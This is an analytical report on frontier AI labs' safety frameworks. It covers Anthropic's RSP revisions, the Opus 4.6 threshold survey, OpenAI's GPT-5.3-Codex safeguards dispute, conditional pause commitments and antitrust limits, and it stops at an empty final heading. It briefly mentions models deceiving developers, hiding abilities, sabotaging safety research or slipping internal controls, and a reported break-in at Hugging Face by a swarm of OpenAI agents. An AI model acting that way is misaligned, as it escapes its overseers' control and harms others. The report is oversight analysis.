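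The pressure matters most in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where the lab can no longer make a good case that a model's risk is low, but nobody can make a broadly convincing case that it is high. His example is the biological risk that led Anthropic to switch on ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to act and late enough to persuade governments. He expects models to stay in the grey zone for a long time.

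If he is right, the burden of proof will decide most cases. On the same evidence, a model in the grey zone counts as having crossed the threshold if the lab has to show that the risk is low, but not if critics have to show that it is high. Version 2.0 of the RSP put the burden on Anthropic, and the decision on Opus 4.6 tested how much Anthropic had to show to meet it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

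Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, which version 3.0 of the RSP soon removed, covered models able to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. A company with such a model could speed up its own research until its methods for assessing risk no longer kept pace. For models that crossed the threshold, the RSP had required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case addressing the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own.

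Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this ability out, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, the model had to speed up a piece of software, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold using an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Anthropic concluded that the tests were no longer useful evidence that a model was below the threshold, and based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

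The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was possible already. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gave the final count as 0 of 16.

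There were reasons to doubt the five answers. Some of those respondents had also written that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, and staff said it lost track of large codebases and was bad at revising its plans. But Anthropic set no pass mark for the survey beforehand, and it followed up only with the people whose answers pointed to danger, so it would not have caught anyone who answered "unlikely" after misreading the question.

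An outside check came later. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR completed in April, found further problems with the survey:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1 percent or 49 percent.
- The opening line told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question sat under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
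- One of the five people never directly answered that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering something different, but METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold.
- A model could speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

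METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. So Anthropic probably got the right answer from inadequate evidence, and the best confirmation didn't exist when it had to decide. METR wrote under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing.

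Several things count in Anthropic's favour. It published the original answers, called this case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and wrote that it was in a grey zone. It also prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that the threshold would have required. It had promised to do this for every frontier model stronger than Opus 4.5 so that compliance would not depend on a subjective call. Since the model already had ASL-3 security, deciding that it had crossed the threshold would have changed little in practice. The survey would be much harder to defend as the basis for a decision that could stop a release.

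Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but also that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next one. By May, Anthropic was relying partly on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model. This comparative claim is easier to establish than an absolute claim about danger, but it is only as reassuring as the earlier judgement about the stronger model.

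### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

After OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without one of the safeguards that its own framework then required, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The safeguard in question was meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, rather than to stop malicious users. Such behavior is more dangerous in a model that hacks well, because the model might be able to get around the controls on its use inside the company.

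OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require the safeguards for internal use of any High cyber model. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in a later version.

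Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". A summary written before the dispute is better evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks labs' safety policies, wrote *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when OpenAI published the framework in April 2025. His list of what High cyber ability would trigger included safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, marked "probably". So a careful reader had reached the Midas Project's interpretation before there was a release to argue about, though he was not certain of it. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity is credible, but the company had ten months to notice the problem and resolved it in its own favour on the day it released the model.

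The claim about autonomy is weaker. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or set threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Elsewhere in the same system card, it interpreted the model's success in the simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers had also seen the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. Without a set threshold, this evidence cannot prove that the model had enough autonomy to trigger the safeguards.

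OpenAI also switched the burden of proof between the two halves of the rule. It assumed that the model had the dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but when it had no good test for autonomy, it assumed that the model lacked it. The safeguards triggered by the hacking assumption were ready, while those that a cautious assumption about autonomy would have required were not. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and would not have been an adequate safeguard against autonomy.

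This looks more like Serbia's reply than anything in the Opus 4.6 decision does, because OpenAI accepted the rule but attached a condition that decided the matter. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along, but outsiders can't check what a company intended. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with California's law, which makes a lab's published framework binding. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

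In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Johnston raised the matter again and asked where the safeguards were now. The models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's added condition. The break-in shows how soon OpenAI needed the safeguards after deciding that it didn't yet need them. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models involved were later and stronger.

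### Telling honest uncertainty from evasion

A lab that admits doubt may be candid or preparing an excuse. The wording is often the same in both cases, so it is easier to judge what the lab does about its doubt.

| Sign of honest uncertainty | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt leads to more protection | Yes, a sabotage report the threshold would have required | Yes for hacking by users, no for autonomy |
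| The lab sets the pass mark before it sees the result | Not for the survey that decided the matter | Yes for hacking, no for autonomy |
| The lab checks reassuring evidence as hard as alarming evidence | No, it went back only to the five worrying answers | No, it accepted substitute tests as enough to dismiss autonomy |
| The lab settles what its rule means before the rule applies | Yes | No, it explained the rule in the release document |

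Anthropic does better on this comparison, but by less than its reputation suggests. The row on checking reassuring evidence is probably the most useful for a reader, because a lab can fail there even if every employee acts in good faith. Disclosure alone proves less than it seems to, because although both companies deserve credit for publishing the facts their critics used against them, neither had to change its decision as a result.

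Labs can fairly answer that any fixed test will sometimes be wrong. If Anthropic had gone by its automated tests alone for Opus 4.6, it would have declared that the model could replace a researcher, and METR's later evidence indicates that this would have been false. A company that had to stop every time an outdated test gave a false alarm would soon stop taking its tests seriously or would write easier ones.

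But a fixed test could shift the burden of proof to the lab without deciding whether the lab stops. Once a model passed, the lab would have to presume that the model has the dangerous ability until the lab produced stronger evidence to the contrary, and a survey it designed after the tests stopped helping would not be enough. Mowshowitz proposes much the same rule, that if a model aces every test for an ability, the lab should assume the model has it or get better tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a version of this, since the company could overrule a test that had halted training only after writing a better one. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that it "may" build more tests of long research tasks.

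## Spotting deadlines and rules that move as a model nears release

A lab that can no longer argue that its model is below a threshold can still change the threshold, much as a government in a similar position lets its deadline pass and keeps talking. Anthropic revised its RSP eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and several of those revisions affected when a safeguard was due or how strong it had to be.

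### What a target learns when a deadline passes

On 9 May 2013 a Philippine coast guard crew fired on a Taiwanese fishing boat and killed a fisherman. Taiwan gave the Philippines 72 hours, until midnight on 14 May, to apologise, pay compensation, punish those responsible and open talks on fishing, or face sanctions. The two sides were still discussing an apology at midnight, and Taiwan did not act until the next morning, when it rejected the apology as inadequate, stopped hiring Filipino workers and set a new deadline of 6 p.m. that day. After that deadline also passed, Taiwan added eight more sanctions and kept them until August, after the Philippines had formally apologised.

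This is a mild case, since Taiwan imposed the sanctions only hours late. But the Philippines had seen that an unsatisfactory answer could lead to more talks and a second deadline.

The damage is greater when nothing follows. Suppose a target thinks at first that the issuer is equally likely to be firm or bluffing. A firm issuer acts on time in nine cases out of ten, and a bluffing one never does. (These numbers are invented.) If the deadline passes without action, the chance that the issuer is firm falls to

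(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9 percent

Any second deadline starts from that 9 percent.

The United States took care not to let the deadline for Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait slip. President George H. W. Bush offered to send his secretary of state, James Baker, to Baghdad, and Iraq proposed 12 January 1991, three days before the United Nations deadline. Washington refused the date as too late. On 14 January it also rejected a French plan that combined Iraqi withdrawal with steps towards a Middle East peace conference. The bombing began about 19 hours after the deadline.

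George and Simons note that the Bush administration turned to coercive diplomacy partly because it lacked the political support and military readiness for war when the crisis began. By January it had both, so it had little to gain from waiting. A lab whose safeguards are unfinished when a model needs them does have something to gain from waiting.

A framework's deadline arrives when a model crosses a threshold, so a lab can postpone it without asking anyone for more time. The lab can redefine the threshold, test less often and so detect the crossing later, or require the safeguard to withstand less.

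### Anthropic's revisions, version by version

The table classifies the main changes by their effect, which is not always how Anthropic described them.

| Version and date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Maximum time between full rounds of tests rises from three months to six | Loosened |
| | Early signs of autonomy lead to more tests, not automatically to ASL-3 | Loosened |
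| | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tightened |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightened |
| | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance disappears | Loosened |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment removed | Loosened |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarified, in favour of the higher bar |
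| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold also requires doubling the fastest past pace | Loosened |
| | Risk Reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier, and fewer staff must see the full text | Loosened |
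| | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tightened |

The testing interval is the clearest example of a lab changing a rule it had just failed to meet. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests, and that a three-month cycle pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. That is a reasonable complaint, and Anthropic still had to test after any fourfold increase in effective compute, but it extended the interval by about three months, roughly thirty times the length of the delay.

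The company also admitted that it had not designed one set of tests to leave the sixfold safety buffer the policy described. Version 2.0 dropped that number as well. Outsiders know about both shortfalls only because Anthropic reported them.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy shows why a reader shouldn't rely on a lab's summary of its changes. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have needed ASL-4 tests before it had an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic discloses the change in the policy's changelog and explains that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. But its updates page describes "minor updates" and mentions only the weaker promise that replaced the old one, to reconsider the thresholds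 whenever it upgrades safeguards.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

The most awkwardly timed change is a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The footnote extended the exclusion to every sophisticated insider and every insider compromised by a state.

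Anthropic argued that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The argument is plausible, but it was just as plausible a year earlier, and Anthropic made the change shortly before it would have had to meet the standard.

Labs release models so often that a revision can fall shortly before a release by chance. If a lab releases a model every two months, about one revision in eight will fall within the eight days before a release. This case is more telling because the release depended on the standard that Anthropic had narrowed.

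Karnofsky says that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met comfortably. So the footnote may have settled a real ambiguity, but in a way that made the release easier.

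### How the AI research threshold rose

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers wondered whether doubling researchers' productivity would count. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company ruled that out, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. It also added that models would cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

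Anthropic gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, overall progress is ninefold, and doubling that pace means 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic would compare the actual pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut progress to threefold a year, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold, then each year brings two years' worth of progress (3 × 3 = 9). AI has therefore doubled the pace, and the numerical test is met.

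Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds a second comparison, with the fastest pace the company had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If that pace was ninefold, progress would now have to be 81-fold, and the same lab with the same models would no longer have crossed the threshold.

The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may stay steady. But if AI is doing half the work of maintaining that pace, the lab already depends heavily on its models, which was one of the dangers the older wording would have caught. The change also affects when an outside review becomes compulsory, because that requirement uses the same definition.

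Anthropic's next Risk Report covered its models as of a date it chose, one week after version 3.4 took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that those models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing for Anthropic's share sale, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. The higher bar could therefore have delayed the declaration by at most four months.

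Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel weapons easier to cross in one way and harder in another. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but the model has to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment. A model that gives experts substantial help without replacing anyone could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. In October 2026, the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap still used the old definition.

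Anthropic says it needs the 30-day allowance for Risk Reports in order to be thorough. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a gap of that length would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

### Promises with a date

Some commitments do have calendar deadlines, which makes them much easier to check.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | At least six companies missed it |
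| xAI: replace its draft framework with a revised version | May 2025 | Published in August 2025 |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Release, March 2025 | Published three weeks later |
| Anthropic: internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished three days early |
| Anthropic: inventory of what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
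| Anthropic: check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Anthropic: beat outside hackers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met in October 2026 |

The Paris summit deadline led Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to publish frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the meeting opened. The deadline had less effect on xAI, which brought a draft, promised to revise it within three months, and took six months to do so.

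Instead of extending a deadline, companies can also redefine the event that makes a report due and say that the deadline hasn't arrived. When people asked for Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report, Google said the model was an experimental release, although the public could already use it. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model.

Anthropic's record on its own roadmap is mixed but unusually easy to follow. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of every change, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the old wording of each goal. The best result is in jailbreak testing, where an automated system matched or beat the best outside submission to the company's bug bounty in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months.

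The security inventory is a clearer case of a moving deadline. On 5 May, ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that the staff could do more basic security work. Anthropic said that work would do more for safety, which may well be right, and it had warned in April that it might give the inventory lower priority. The result in October included working prototypes but little of the physical security in the original plan.

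The goal concerning Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, ended less well. Anthropic says it red-teamed its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date. In July it had also "clarified" that the 90-day deadline for publishing a new constitution runs from the deployment of a model trained on it, not from the internal change, so the 90 days start later.

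The Risk Reports themselves were on time. Anthropic issued the first in February 2026, and its August report, *Risk Report* (2026), came within the six months the policy allows. The August report has a section on the company's changes to the RSP since the previous report.

### Revising early or invoking the escape clause

Besides the effect on rivals, Karnofsky had an internal reason for removing the pause commitment early. If Anthropic had kept the commitment until it applied, staff would have had two incompatible plans, one listing the safeguards they could achieve and another listing those the company officially required. Managers would have had to tell everyone emphatically to work from the achievable plan. He concedes that waiting would not obviously have been wrong.

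A lab can instead keep the rule and openly invoke the escape clause. Under METR's original 2023 design, it would then have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe. Outsiders would learn a fact about a particular model when it matters, whereas they learn only what the lab intends to do from an early revision.

Karnofsky expects that nobody would react, and events in November 2026 offer a little evidence for this, at least where investors are concerned. Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing that it had met its most serious threshold, and its record public offering went ahead nine days later. But Anthropic was not admitting that its work had become unsafe, and a prospectus is unlikely to alarm a government. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company itself also acted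 that month, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Karnofsky is right that a lab that already knows it won't keep a rule should say so early, while employees, customers and officials still have time to respond. But his argument doesn't justify dropping the announcement along with the rule. Anthropic kept part of the announcement, since each Risk Report must discuss whether the company has crossed its recommended thresholds and whether it meets the matching standards. These reports can be six months apart, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

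Whether a change counts as early should also depend on how far the model is from release, not on the calendar. The footnote in version 2.2 came nine months before the big rewrite, but it was still a last-minute change.

### Comparing two versions of a framework

1. Compare the full texts, using a redline if there is one. By May 2026 Anthropic had posted redlines for four of its seven revisions, and version 2.1 was not among them.
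2. Look for old promises that have no counterpart in the new text. Summaries of changes are better at describing additions.
3. For each threshold, try to think of a model that would cross it under one version but not the other. If only the old version would catch it, the lab has loosened the rule. Where the lab says it has clarified something, find out which reading it ruled out.
4. For each safeguard, list the attackers it has to stop. For tests and reports, write down the longest gap allowed.
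5. Search for every other rule that uses a redefined term.
6. Put the effective date next to the lab's next release or test results, and ask whether it could have gone ahead under the old text. Don't expect any notice: Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

This procedure detects less than it used to, because Anthropic's standard for a good safety argument can weaken without any change to the policy's text. A reader also has to compare successive Risk Reports to see whether evidence that worried the company in one report no longer does in the next.

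## Reading commitments that depend on what rivals do

The current version of Anthropic's RSP commits the company to delaying development in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors do. Other labs' frameworks contain similar conditions. In effect, each lab agrees that dangerous models call for restraint, but will hold back only if its rivals do so first or all the labs do so together. The condition is usually easy to find in the text, but it is harder to tell who judges whether rivals have met it, and on what evidence.

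### The clauses side by side

Some competitor clauses let a lab weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless, while others require it to strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind.

| Clause | Condition | Consequence | Who decides, on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's design, 2023 | Stopping would only let less careful labs get ahead | The lab may continue, but must tell staff, board and governments that this is unsafe | The lab, on its own judgement |
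| Anthropic's RSP, version 2 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the danger and press for regulation | Anthropic, with no stated standard |
| RSP version 3: Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | Anthropic delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic, on "clear evidence" |
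| RSP version 3: careful competitors | Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Anthropic delays until it matches their precautions | Anthropic, on "strong evidence" |
| RSP version 3: one better safeguard | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Anthropic, on "strong evidence" |
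| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own if this adds little risk, it says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival | OpenAI, which must "rigorously confirm" the facts |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Other labs don't adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either | Google DeepMind, with no stated standard |

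In every row, the lab itself decides whether its clause applies. Among the clauses that loosen safeguards, OpenAI's is the best drafted, because the company has to announce when it uses the clause and share information showing that it is still more careful than its rival. It also has to wait until the rival has built the model, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast under version 2 of its policy. Google DeepMind's wording gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

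Two of the version 3 scenarios call for delay, which makes the scenarios look stricter than they are. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" to conclude that it is safely ahead, and the commitment lapses as soon as it no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so doubt always releases it. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if all competitors have strong safety arguments, so one careless competitor cancels it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

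In April 2026 Anthropic added that the scenarios don't stop it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Nobody could show that the company had broken this promise, because considering a pause is enough to keep it.

If two labs adopted the clause about careful competitors, each could wait for strong evidence that the other was safe before delaying anything, and both could carry on indefinitely without breaking their commitments.

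### When "we will if you will" changes anything

The value of such a promise depends mostly on what a lab would gain by continuing while its rival paused. The payoffs in the tables below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the lab's payoff first and the rival's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

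The lab does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

A conditional promise doesn't help here if the labs face the choice only once. Suppose the rival believes the promise and pauses first. The lab then gets 3 if it keeps its promise and 5 if it breaks it. The rival can predict that the lab will break it, so the rival won't pause first.

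The promise is more credible if the labs expect to face the same choice again and a lab that cheats loses its rival's cooperation for good. A lab that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a lab that keeps its word gets 3 each time. With these numbers, a lab does at least as well by keeping its promise if the chance of another round is at least one half after every round. Leaders who think the next model will decide the race would put that chance lower.

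The next table is the same except that continuing while the other side pauses is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the lab's leaders fear the model they would be building.

| Assurance game | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lab's best choice is now to do whatever its rival does. "We will pause if you do" is believable, because a lab that sees its rival pause has no reason to break its commitment. But if both labs are racing, neither has a reason to stop, and the lab will pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause. At 40 percent, pausing is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, while continuing is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

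Verification can change the lab's decision. Suppose the lab would quickly find out if its rival had carried on, and could then resume work itself, so that pausing alone gets it 0.8 instead of 0. The expected payoff from pausing is now 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.68, and the lab pauses. It now needs to be only about 17 percent confident that its rival will pause, instead of 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, quick detection helps only if it cuts the payoff from cheating from 5 to below 3, which turns the game into an assurance game.

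### A rival that would use the opening

Karnofsky objects that some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies have a 5 in the cell where the others have a 2, and one of them can be enough to prevent a joint pause. If a lab has three rivals and thinks each is independently 75 percent likely to want a joint pause, the chance that all three do is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. That is below the 50 percent the lab needs, even though it thinks each rival will probably want to pause.

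Labs could also face a version of the danger that an opponent strikes first, as Japan did in 1941. A rival that expects the leader to stop at a published threshold knows when to put all its resources into catching up. A joint limit announced in advance could similarly give every lab a reason to train as far as it could before the limit took effect.

The objection is strong against a leader that pauses alone but weaker against a joint pause with good verification, because an opportunist would then have to refuse openly or cheat without getting caught.

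### Slowing down together, June to September 2026

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can design and build its own successor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's central offer. Anthropic expected that, given ways to verify what other companies were doing, it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

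The conditions were demanding. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic was predicting its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise, and it could often truthfully say that the others hadn't met the conditions.

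However, both the offer and the history suit an assurance game. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) addressed part of that problem. In it, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

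The statement committed no company to anything. But John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where a lab that wants to pause has to believe its rivals do too. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

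On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He was worried that AI had started to speed up its own development, and about the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally.
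2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. If he is right, the companies are in an assurance game. But he also wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China. So even the joint slowdown depends on Chinese projects, which have not agreed to it.

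The heads of three competing labs backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman named a specific action. He called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

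That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, tried to call the bluff by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt.

The dare was only partly fair. The labs had mostly said they would slow down together, so declining to slow down alone wouldn't prove they were bluffing. A lab can safely make a conditional promise like this because critics can't test it without first getting its rivals to slow down. But Sacks did identify the part the labs could do alone, and what they did in the following months is some evidence of whether they meant it.

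Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. That is a reason to watch who sets the terms, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two days later, ABC News listed his pushback among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the profit motive. Amodei's second and third steps both needed the Trump administration's help.

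### The antitrust obstacle

Labs that agree to pause together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

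Felstead doubts a safety argument would reliably save it, even if a court agreed to weigh one. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a lab's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

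The risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Assurance for rivals |
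|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Little |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still restricts another's output | More |
| The labs sign a pausing agreement with each other | High | Most |

The last column is this report's addition, but it follows from Felstead's main point. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defecting make a joint pause believable, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. The law therefore pushes labs towards loose public statements like those of 12 September, which offer little reassurance.

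Even those statements led chatbot subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

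Both positions are reasonable because they concern different actions. A lab needs no waiver to admit evaluators or delay its own model, but it may well need one to promise a competitor that it will stop at a certain point. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models pass specified thresholds, since developers would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring. In June he saw no sign that such a statute was coming.

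### The Accord of 29 September

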